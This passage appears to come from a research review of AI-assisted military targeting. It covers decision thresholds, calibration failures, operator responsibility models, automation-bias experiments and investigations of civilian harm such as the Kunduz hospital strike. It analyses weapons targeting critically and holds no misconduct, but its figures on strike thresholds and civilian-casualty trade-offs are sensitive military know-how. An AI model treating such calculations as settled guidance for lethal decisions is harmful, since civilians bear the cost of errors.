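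Shay, in *The Jevons Paradox and the Economy of Drone Strikes*, compares drone strikes with coal use in nineteenth-century Britain. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found more uses for cheaper power. In Shay's hypothetical example, a cruise missile would kill a militant leader and 20 civilians, while a drone would kill the same man and 10 civilians. If officials also strike lesser militants because the toll is lower, two drone strikes would kill as many civilians as the single missile, and three would kill 10 more.

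Software that finds targets could have a larger effect. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines people identifying 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system producing 50 a day, about 180 times as many. If an army attacked all of them, harm per strike would have to fall by the same factor to keep total harm constant. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or reach every target. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that AI removes this practical restraint, so destruction could grow even if every strike were lawful.

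Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett make a similar point in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They expect AI to lead to more targets rather than more accurate targeting, and think precision per strike becomes a misleading measure as the number of strikes grows. The pace of recent bombing fits their concern. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of their 2026 campaign in Iran. That exceeds the total for the first six months of bombing against ISIS, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. But a war against a state offers far more targets than one against an insurgent group, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from software.

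Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such systems would have bombed less or bombed as much as their analysts could manage. More strikes may also stop more attackers. That benefit probably shrinks as an army works down its list, because it has already struck the most dangerous targets it could find. The share of real targets among the remaining candidates is likely to fall too, which would make a fixed cut-off less accurate.

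The strike-volume effect can occur even when a person applies the final threshold. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that decision-support software could greatly increase civilian deaths while people remain in charge. Careful approval slows the strikes, but a threshold limits only the risk in each one. Shay would therefore cap civilian deaths per area and period, and stop further strikes once an army reached the cap.

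### The same error in every weapon

The formula for β minimises average harm and does not account for how errors cluster. Suppose an army has 100 weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of a failure that makes it attack the wrong targets. If the failures are independent, an average of one weapon will fail, and the chance of ten or more failing is less than one in a million. If all 100 weapons share a software flaw that some condition on the battlefield has a 1 per cent chance of triggering, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them fail together.

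Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the main difference in risk between autonomous weapons and those with a person in the loop is how much damage a failing weapon can do before somebody steps in. That damage depends on how hazardous the weapon's task is and how long the failure lasts. An operator who must approve each shot can stop after the first bad one, while an autonomous weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. An article in Small Wars Journal applies the point to the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British aircraft in 2003. It attributes that failure to the identification system of a single battery, and warns that an equivalent fault today would recur wherever the same AI model was running.

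People make shared mistakes too, as when several crews rely on one faulty target list. An operator protects against a shared flaw only if he has a different source of information or notices that something is going wrong. Scharre concludes that better testing can reduce the risk but never eliminate it, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can check.

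### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

Even an accurate system may be badly calibrated. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) describes a test of six ways of getting GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to express its uncertainty about 500 target images. Accuracy stayed between 89 and 93 per cent, but the quality of the confidence figures varied widely. Language models may be especially hard to use with thresholds. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the confidence they state in words is unreliable and changes with the phrasing of the question, and the training that makes them more helpful tends to worsen their calibration.

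Engineers can calibrate a system's confidence using examples whose true labels they know. But *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out that for years most researchers tested calibration methods only on images like those in the training data. Conditions in war seldom match the training data for long. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that models for satellite images became overconfident when the images were degraded. One design roughly halved the overconfidence under severe degradation with similar accuracy, but it was less well calibrated on clean images.

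Unfamiliar conditions can increase either error. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews road-driving research in which a detector trained on one set of street scenes and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects. Its designers had tuned the thresholds on familiar data, which did not guarantee any particular miss rate on other data. A weapon that failed the same way in fog would endanger few civilians directly, but its users might wrongly conclude that no targets were there.

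The opposite failure occurs when civilians start to look like targets. Suppose the weapon with a d′ of 2 and the strict cut-off of 2.33 is used at harvest time, when long-handled tools raise every farmer's score by one standard deviation. It would then hit about 73 civilians instead of eight, although officers would still see the strict setting on the screen. That is more civilians than the loose cut-off would have hit in the conditions the designers expected.

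A perfectly calibrated weapon can still reflect the wrong values. If a government considers a false engagement 3.6 times as bad as a missed target, the formula gives the cut-off of 2.33. If a contractor enters a ratio of two thirds instead, the weapon uses 1.49 and kills 47 more civilians without any malfunction. *Removable Defects* (2026), which is about machines that must decide when to refer a choice to someone else, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that it must change with the stakes. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) want American agencies to check that the objectives and trade-offs written into their systems match national values and the law, including the law of armed conflict. Agencies can check this only if somebody writes the ratio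 down, and few officials may want to do that for civilian lives.

### How much the operator contributes

An operator who must approve each attack could catch some of these errors. Douer and Meyer built the ResQu model to measure how much such a person really determines. Their formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is whether an object is attacked and Y is the machine's classification of it. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain an observer would be about whether the next object will be attacked. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns the machine's classification, and in the model this remainder comes from the operator. If the operator always follows the machine, nothing remains and his responsibility is zero. If the machine's classification gives no clue to what he will do, it is 100 per cent.

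Suppose the machine in the example of the thousand people has a d′ of 2 and the loose cut-off, and is now joined by an operator who has a d′ of 1 and uses its advice as well as anyone could. He would approve attacks on about 92 per cent of the people the machine classified as targets and attack fewer than 1 per cent of the others. His responsibility would be just under 20 per cent.

This agrees with the published results, in which human responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero at three times. When the person is three times as sensitive as the machine, the person is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally sensitive, human responsibility is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good at the task and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor.

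These figures rest on the favourable assumptions that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, weighs errors as the designers did and has information independent of the machine's, such as his own camera view when the machine relies on radio signals. They also depend on the system's behaviour staying the same over time and the scores following bell curves of equal width. The model leaves out time pressure, so its results are the same whether the person is in the loop or on it. An operator who sees only what the machine shows him, or who approves out of habit, would contribute less than the model predicts. Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) later compared the model with people's behaviour.

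The results change when the operator's weighting of errors differs from the machine's. Suppose the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, and the operator's β is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. His responsibility then rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, because he overrules advice based on a weighting he does not share. If the operator is instead three times as sensitive as the machine, the difference in β has little effect, because he was already relying on his own judgment.

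Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and may leave operators to take the blame for outcomes they barely influenced. The model supports the point about blame, but an operator with a small share of responsibility can still save lives. In the example, he reduces the civilians hit from 54 to 47 and the targets hit only from 139 to 138. Meyer and Kuchar would call this a small gain, since a machine with a d′ of 2 that gives only a yes or no and a person with a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of at most about 2.06. If the screen showed the machine's full score instead, the combined d′ could reach 2.24, and the system could hit about 150 targets and 48 civilians.

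An operator can also have high responsibility and still make bad decisions. One who tossed a coin for every object would score 100 per cent. One who ignored the machine and trusted his own weaker judgement would score about 96 per cent, and with the same values he would hit about 55 civilians and only 63 targets. Meyer and Kuchar warn that adding a person to a very good machine can worsen the results in this way, just as a poor machine can mislead a good operator. Because the measure is an average, it could also hide one veto that stopped a massacre. For investigations of particular attacks, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops separate measures of responsibility for single past events.

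### Two keys

Another way to combine a person and a machine is to let either of them veto an attack, as when two officers must both turn a key. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, propose a version in which the machine can only prevent attacks. It would block a strike if it detected signs of surrender or protected symbols such as the red cross. A protected object would then be hit only if both the operator and the machine failed to recognise it, but a mistake by either would be enough to spare a lawful target.

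Whether adding a second key works better than tightening the machine's threshold depends on how sensitive the second key is. Suppose an army wants to limit the number of civilians hit in the example to about four. With the machine acting alone, it could tighten the cut-off to 2.6 and hit 55 targets. It could instead keep the loose cut-off and add an equally sensitive operator who has independent information and the same values, and who judges each case without seeing the machine's advice. The two keys together would then hit 97 targets and still only about four civilians. With an operator only half as sensitive, they would hit about as many civilians but just 44 targets, so the army would do better to tighten the machine's threshold and leave the operator out.

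The operator's independence from the machine matters as much as the operator's skill. If both always made the same mistakes, requiring the operator's approval would change nothing, and the army would be back to 54 civilians and 139 targets. An operator who checks the machine's choices on the machine's own video feed may be close to that case.

*Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) reports a test outside warfare in which two AI evaluators judged whether 720 replies showed a particular behaviour. The better evaluator alone found 72 per cent of the real cases and raised about two false alarms among the 495 replies that did not show the behaviour. Requiring both to agree removed the false alarms but cut the share of real cases found to 51 per cent, so the rule missed 47 more cases to avoid about two false alarms. The trade-off was poor because the better evaluator raised so few false alarms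 to begin with. According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), requiring agreement may work best where real cases are rare, since most of the potential errors there are false alarms. The market street, with one fighter among 200 men, fits that description. Requiring agreement may be less suitable for a ship under missile attack, where real threats are not rare and the crew may have no time for a second opinion.

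The machine in Devitt and colleagues' proposal has a narrower task than the operator, which should limit how often it blocks lawful strikes by mistake. It does not have to identify enemies, and a clearly marked hospital tent is much easier to recognise than a fighter. Devitt and colleagues expect mistaken blocks to be only occasional. An enemy could cause more by painting red crosses on tanks, so they suggest checking symbols against the vehicle's shape and reported position, and making it illegal to deceive such systems.

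## Experiments on people deciding whether to fire

Douer and Meyer's model assumes an operator who knows how good the machine is and weighs its advice accordingly. Students, cadets, soldiers and police officers have done all or part of that job in simulations, and many of the participants behaved quite differently from the operator in the model. Most of these experiments test how people respond to advice or to a threatening figure. A few test how well people set a threshold for a machine to apply.

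### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of a drone mission and registered their predictions beforehand. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two thirds of a second. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Each person did this 12 times without learning whether any answer was right. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing every time was not a safe choice.

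The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it could not process the photographs at all. It was programmed to disagree with the participant in half of the trials, whatever the right answer was.

In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. In the second experiment, conducted online, 423 American adults reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications after a disagreement. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. People reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications even when the machine that disagreed was box-shaped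 and gave its answers as text.

The lower accuracy figures cover only the trials in which the robot disagreed. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's summary, omits this and describes a general fall from about 70 to about 50 per cent. Since people nearly always kept their answer when the robot agreed, the fall across all trials was about half as large, roughly 9 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

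Participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to switch their answers than those who had first seen enemies, so participants were harder to persuade to attack than to hold fire. Those who kept their answers had been more confident in them, and those whose first answer was wrong switched more often.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed. That would have been hard in 12 trials, because a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would still have disagreed with the students about four times, compared with six for the random one. Participants in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them good reason to switch, but they were mistaken to assume it was competent without any evidence.

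The students' readiness to change their answers would have helped them if the robot had been accurate. Suppose it had been right 90 per cent of the time, and the students had still reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers after a disagreement, whether or not those answers were right. Their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 82 per cent. Always deferring would have raised it to 90 per cent, so with this robot the same behaviour would count as too little trust. The experiments therefore can't show whether machine advice makes targeting worse overall, but they do show that people who cannot check the advice are poor protection against a machine that has stopped working, for example because the weather or the enemy's vehicles have changed.

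Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with trained personnel. The task also tested memory, because participants could not look at the marked photographs again. An analyst with recorded video can often replay it if there is time.

People may defer less when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and Holbrook's participants might have said the same. Approving a strike also involves both moral and factual questions, and someone who would never let a machine decide how many bystanders may die could still accept its identification of a building as a headquarters.

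### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on military advice. It involved 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing the shapes of its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI system, and was described either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

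Horowitz and Kahn expected automation bias to be worst among people who knew a little about AI, because they thought people who knew nothing would distrust it and people who knew a lot would recognise its limits. The results fitted this prediction. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The estimate for the most knowledgeable and experienced people is the least certain, because there were few of them. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

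Overall, people changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher figures from the drone experiments. Random advice would contradict people about half the time, so they may have switched in nearly half of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

Switching is also not always a sign of bias. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so listening to a well-tested system would have been sensible. Participants who got all five right switched 18 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

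In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences. The cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made almost no difference to the civilians.

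Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The academy also selects its students, and these cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. Still, this is the best available evidence that automation bias is stronger in some potential operators of targeting systems than in others. The cadets had no commander waiting for an answer, though, and training individuals would not correct an army's procedures if these required staff to trust software more than they should, which Kahn and colleagues warn could happen.

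They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice. These figures are probably misleading. The cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, about as many as the design would produce if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If it did, much of the supposed aversion was just cadets keeping answers that were already right.

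Douer and Meyer provide better evidence of too little trust. They tested their responsibility formula in two laboratory experiments with a classification task. People's measured share of responsibility for the outcome mostly matched the formula's predictions, except when people were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. These people relied on the system too little, and so took on more responsibility than was best for the results.

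### Setting the machine's threshold

The closest laboratory comparison of human-set and computed thresholds used a simulated factory. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to inspect products with a sensor. A light turned red if the sensor's reading was above a threshold and green if it was below. The students set the threshold, then used only the light to decide whether to discard each product.

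In some batches 15 per cent of the products were faulty, and in others 85 per cent. Students lost 120 points for one kind of error and 50 for the other, and which error had the larger penalty also varied between batches. They knew the fault rates and penalties, so they had the inputs for the β formula. They could earn up to about seven dollars for a good score, and could change the threshold after every ten products.

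A third of the students received no other help. Another third also saw how often a red or green light would be right at any threshold they tried. The rest saw detection rates, meaning the share of faulty products that would get a red light and the share of intact ones that would get a green light. The table converts the average settings of the last two groups into how certain a fault would have to be for the light to turn red.

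| Share faulty | Worse error | Best setting | Students who saw how often the lights would be right | Students who saw detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Missed fault | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 15% | False alarm | 71% | 55% | 36% |
| 85% | Missed fault | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| 85% | False alarm | 71% | 50% | 84% |

The best level of certainty to require depends only on the costs of the two errors. Students who saw how often the lights would be right required about 50 per cent certainty in every batch, as if the two errors were equally bad. They adjusted almost perfectly for the share of faulty products but almost ignored the costs. Students who saw detection rates responded a little more to the costs, but they required far too little certainty when faults were rare and usually too much when faults were common.

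The batches closest to the situation of a weapon operating among civilians had few faults and heavy penalties for false alarms. In those batches, the students' average settings would have caused about two to four times as many false alarms as the best setting.

These errors lost the students many points. The detection rates that Botzer and colleagues report imply that students using the best settings would have lost about 5 points per product. Students who saw how often the lights would be right lost 8.7, those who saw detection rates lost 9.9, and those without extra help lost 11.8. Leaving the threshold in the middle of the scale and always following the light would have lost them about 9.5, so only the first group benefited from being able to adjust the threshold. Some of the losses came from ignoring the light, which the students did in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. A second experiment,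 with 57 students, gave similar results. They again moved the threshold in the right direction when the penalties changed, but only about a third as far as they should have.

Many students said they had looked for a setting that gave about 95 per cent confidence in one kind of result and about 85 per cent in the other. Botzer and colleagues suspect that 95 per cent appealed to them because statistics courses use it. An officer who asks for "90 per cent certainty" because it sounds careful would make the same mistake of choosing a number without comparing the two errors.

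Botzer and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Lehto and others in which people who adjusted a threshold themselves and people whose system set the best threshold automatically performed almost equally well. This was true even though the first group moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time. Small departures from the best threshold usually reduce performance only slightly, which may explain the result. A computed threshold therefore helps most when the best setting is extreme, as it is when targets are very rare or one error is much worse than the other.

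In both experiments, the best threshold could be calculated because the experimenters had fixed the penalty for each error and the share of real cases. The results are a good reason for people to state how bad each error is and let a computer calculate the threshold, rather than choose it by feel. They are much weaker support for a weapon that makes its own estimates during a mission. The students also took only 10 to 17 seconds over each setting, while a weapons programme has months and can employ people who know the formula.

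More experience might not help. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analysed what people would need to adjust an alarm correctly. They concluded that people often cannot find the best setting, partly because they react strongly to false alarms and partly because the necessary information is hard to collect. Both problems would probably be worse in war. After a strike on a wedding party, a commander may tighten the threshold sharply, although one error is weak evidence of how the weapon performs on average. He may also never learn how many launchers the weapon has passed over.

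### Shooting under stress

Researchers have to infer a soldier's or police officer's threshold for firing a gun from their errors, which are common in realistic drills. *A Reasonable Officer* describes a scenario in which 34 participants, or 27.9 per cent, made at least one lethal mistake. Most of them shot a bystander who had suddenly pointed a mobile phone at them. Others shot a man with a knife who was threatening only himself. The odds of shooting the man with the knife rose by 37 per cent with each level of training and by 12 per cent with each year of police service.

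In a close-combat drill reported in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, all 24 participants shot the armed attacker. Six also shot an unarmed person who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed person who was passive. *Heart rate of fire* reports that participants in firearms simulations fired on non-hostile people in about a fifth of the standard scenarios. Designers of such drills choose scenes that are easy to get wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often soldiers or officers shoot the wrong person on duty. They do show that even people with weapons training do not reliably apply a strict threshold for firing.

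Fear can make people more willing to shoot. *Shoot or don't shoot?* tested 36 police officers on video scenes of suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered. In one condition, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers. The officers were more inclined to shoot when they were anxious. According to *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), several laboratory studies have found the same effect using the threat of an electric shock. Participants under this threat hit more enemies but also shot more friendly figures.

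Cantelon and colleagues did not find this effect in an experiment with 79 American soldiers. The soldiers stood in a virtual town while figures in camouflage walked towards them. The researchers blended the friendly and enemy patterns so that some figures were hard to tell apart. On one day a belt gave the soldier a shock for each mistake, and on the other it only vibrated. The threat of a shock changed how quickly the soldiers decided and how confident they felt, but not their sensitivity or their threshold. It raised their physical arousal without making them feel more anxious. Soldiers may resist stress better than other people, or the shocks may have been too mild. The researchers acknowledge that military stress is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory.

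Some people err towards holding fire. Police trainers who played a virtual-reality game in *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* kept a cautious threshold throughout, and most of their mistakes were failures to shoot hostile targets. The friendly figures they did shoot more often had a body type that matched the radio dispatcher's description of a hostile. Wrong information from a trusted source can affect which innocent people are shot even when the threshold is strict, and a decision-support system could have the same effect.

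A person's threshold may also depend on who the target is. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, police officers and civilians playing a shooting game responded faster and with fewer errors to armed Arab men than to armed white men. A machine could learn a similar bias from its training data, but engineers can measure it by running the same software on thousands of test images.

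Training can improve sensitivity. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, links correct decisions to where officers look. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent as the scene unfolded. Comparisons between people and machines may therefore understate what a skilled person can do if they rely on experiments with untrained students.

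Danger to the shooter is the hardest thing to simulate. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a paper about gaze training for police cadets, cites an experiment in which a suspect needed 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers who already had their guns aimed needed 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for proof could therefore be killed. Yet the paper also cites evidence that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until a threat became an attack. If that is typical, simulations may exaggerate how readily people shoot. Simulations also end when the participant fires or holds fire, so researchers can count missed targets but not the people a real attacker would go on to kill.

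## Civilian harm when people identify the target

Investigators who study real strikes can trace what happens after firing, which simulations cannot do. They document the errors that people make in war, the human baseline that an autonomous weapon would have to improve on. Much of the American evidence comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. He and his colleagues have examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, using military records and, where they could, information from outside groups.

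### Mistaken identity

According to a report by Lewis on human control of weapons (CNA, 2018), about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification. Soldiers or aircrews attacked civilians they took for enemies, and more precise bombs do not prevent that mistake. For years, American commanders wrongly assumed that civilians died because they were too close to a real target, which helps to explain why early precautions failed. According to Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, the measures that commanders tried between 2006 and 2008 rested on this assumption, and the number of incidents kept rising.

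Some of these mistakes come from how people look or behave. In May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw a group digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the post every day for a week. Nobody in the group wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across his back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

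Other mistakes are misassociations, in which the attacker has good information about a real enemy but attaches it to the wrong person or place. A drone may follow a fighter's car, lose it behind a building and then follow a similar one. Requiring a closer match would help little, because the second car may match just as well. The failure lies in what Sari calls individuation.

Lewis and Ilachinski found that even when the target was real, most civilian harm came from something the attackers had not anticipated. The attackers therefore never had to weigh that harm against the value of the target. Sometimes the weapon missed, damaged more than the planners had calculated or set off a second explosion. In other cases, civilians were inside a building where nobody had seen them, or walked into the area at the last moment. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes people entering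 the area harder to notice, so some crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out first.

People also mistake their own side for the enemy. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the high-intensity fighting in Iraq in 2003. Near Basra that March, two American pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, as a cautious rule would require, and were wrongly told that no friendly forces were nearby. This made them more confident, and they concluded that the objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier.

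### A safety net around the trigger

More time to look does not always prevent civilian harm. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours while a US team on the ground waited to begin a search. Analysts studying the same video reported children in the vehicles, but the drone crew did not pass this on to the ground team, which had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women.

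CNA concludes that international talks on autonomous weapons concentrate too much on who fires the weapon. It recommends a "safety net" across the whole targeting process. Before an operation, planners would learn what normal civilian life in the area looks like and find alternatives to air strikes, such as placing snipers in advance. During the operation, troops would wait when they could and check for passers-by. For autonomous weapons, governments would add testing, policy oversight and limits on where armies use them. CNA (2024) later found failures at similar points in more than 2,000 cases, including communication breakdowns and false assumptions.

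A comparison of aircraft supports this advice. In Afghanistan, drone strikes caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes from manned aircraft, even though drones had good cameras and small weapons. CNA attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the finding applies only to that period and setting. Drones may also have flown different kinds of missions than manned aircraft.

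These studies show that having a person decide whether to fire does little to protect civilians when that person has wrong information. They do not show that a machine would have done better with the same information. Lewis proposes measuring this directly by comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. He argues that if autonomous weapons did so less often, the law might even require armies to use them as a feasible precaution. Such a comparison needs a reliable count of human errors, which armies have rarely kept.

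### Why official counts are a weak baseline

For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) checked the official record of the American-led air war against ISIS by visiting bombed sites. They covered all 103 air strikes they could identify in three areas of northern Iraq during ISIS rule. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition admitted civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate the journalists found was 31 times as high.

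The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so Khan and Gopal asked the coalition to compare the sites with its own log. Thirty sites were within 50 metres of a recorded coalition strike, and six of those strikes (20 per cent) had killed at least 21 civilians in total. Within 600 metres there were 65 sites, where 15 strikes (23 per cent) had killed at least 54. The two shares are similar, so confusion over who dropped the bombs does not explain the result. Thirty strikes is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of deadly strikes runs from about 8 to 39 per cent, but even 8 per cent would be 12 times the official rate.

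The factor of 31 may still be too high for the whole war. All three areas were built up, while the 14,000 strikes presumably included many on isolated positions. But the survey left out western Mosul, where civilian deaths may have been highest.

In about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal found no discernible ISIS target nearby. That is close to CNA's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan, but some of these strikes resulted from outdated information rather than misidentification. Near the town of Qaiyara, an informant reported, perhaps accurately, that there was a mortar under some trees. ISIS had moved it by the time the coalition attacked, and the bombs killed five members of a family living nearby.

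The strike that killed four members of the Razzo family in Mosul in September 2015 shows how such errors disappear from the record. The coalition believed that the family's two houses were an ISIS headquarters. A drone filmed the houses for a total of 95 minutes over three days and recorded men opening a gate for visitors. Analysts saw no women or children outdoors and no weapons, but they reasoned that ISIS would hide its weapons. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* objects that men opening a gate are equally consistent with a family home. The footage made the analysts more confident, though it should have left the odds unchanged. The article also finds nothing in the coalition's report to suggest that further surveillance was not feasible.

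The coalition then posted a video of the strike and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. Within six weeks, an internal review found the family's account credible, but the coalition left the four deaths out of its public count for more than a year. It later called the omission "an administrative oversight". An attacker who mistakes civilians for fighters will usually record them as dead fighters, which hides the false engagement.

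The coalition did not routinely send investigators to the sites, and it rejected most outside allegations, often because its log showed no strike nearby. But the log was unreliable. It recorded the nearest strike as 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although the coalition's own video showed a direct hit on the plant. The New York Times later examined the military's internal assessments and found that officials had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation. The official total for Iraq and Syria was 1,417 civilian deaths.

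If governments judged autonomous weapons against such figures, the machines would have to beat a human record that looks far better than it was. The machines' record could also look better than it was if an army checked their strikes using only the sensor data that had led them to fire.

### Kunduz, October 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour. Doctors Without Borders (MSF), which ran the hospital, says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff. The crew meant to hit a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away.

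The charity had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them in its No Strike List. But Hlad (2015), in *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*, reports that the gunship took off 69 minutes early and the crew did not have the list available. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015), who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that the aircraft's electronic systems then failed, so it could not send video or messages. He said the crew then thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away, where their targeting systems were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intended building, the sensors pointed to an empty field.

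The crew looked for a large building nearby that fitted the ground force's description, and found the hospital. When the gunship came closer, the same coordinates pointed to the correct building. The crew trusted the description instead, and after an exchange with the ground force they aimed at the hospital again. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters that had the No Strike List, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

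A person in the loop can end a mistaken attack early only if word of the mistake reaches them. According to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and hospital staff began calling American officials at about 2:19. Their warnings passed through several levels of command before the officer on the ground stopped the attack at about 2:38.

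A higher threshold might not have stopped the strike, because both the crew and the ground commander believed they had the right building. A rule requiring them to resolve any disagreement between their sources would have been more useful, since the coordinates and the description pointed to different places. An American database already contained the information that could have saved the hospital. CENTCOM (2016) reports that US forces afterwards began loading the No Strike List onto aircraft before take-off and more than 9,000 people received extra training.

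### Kabul, August 2021

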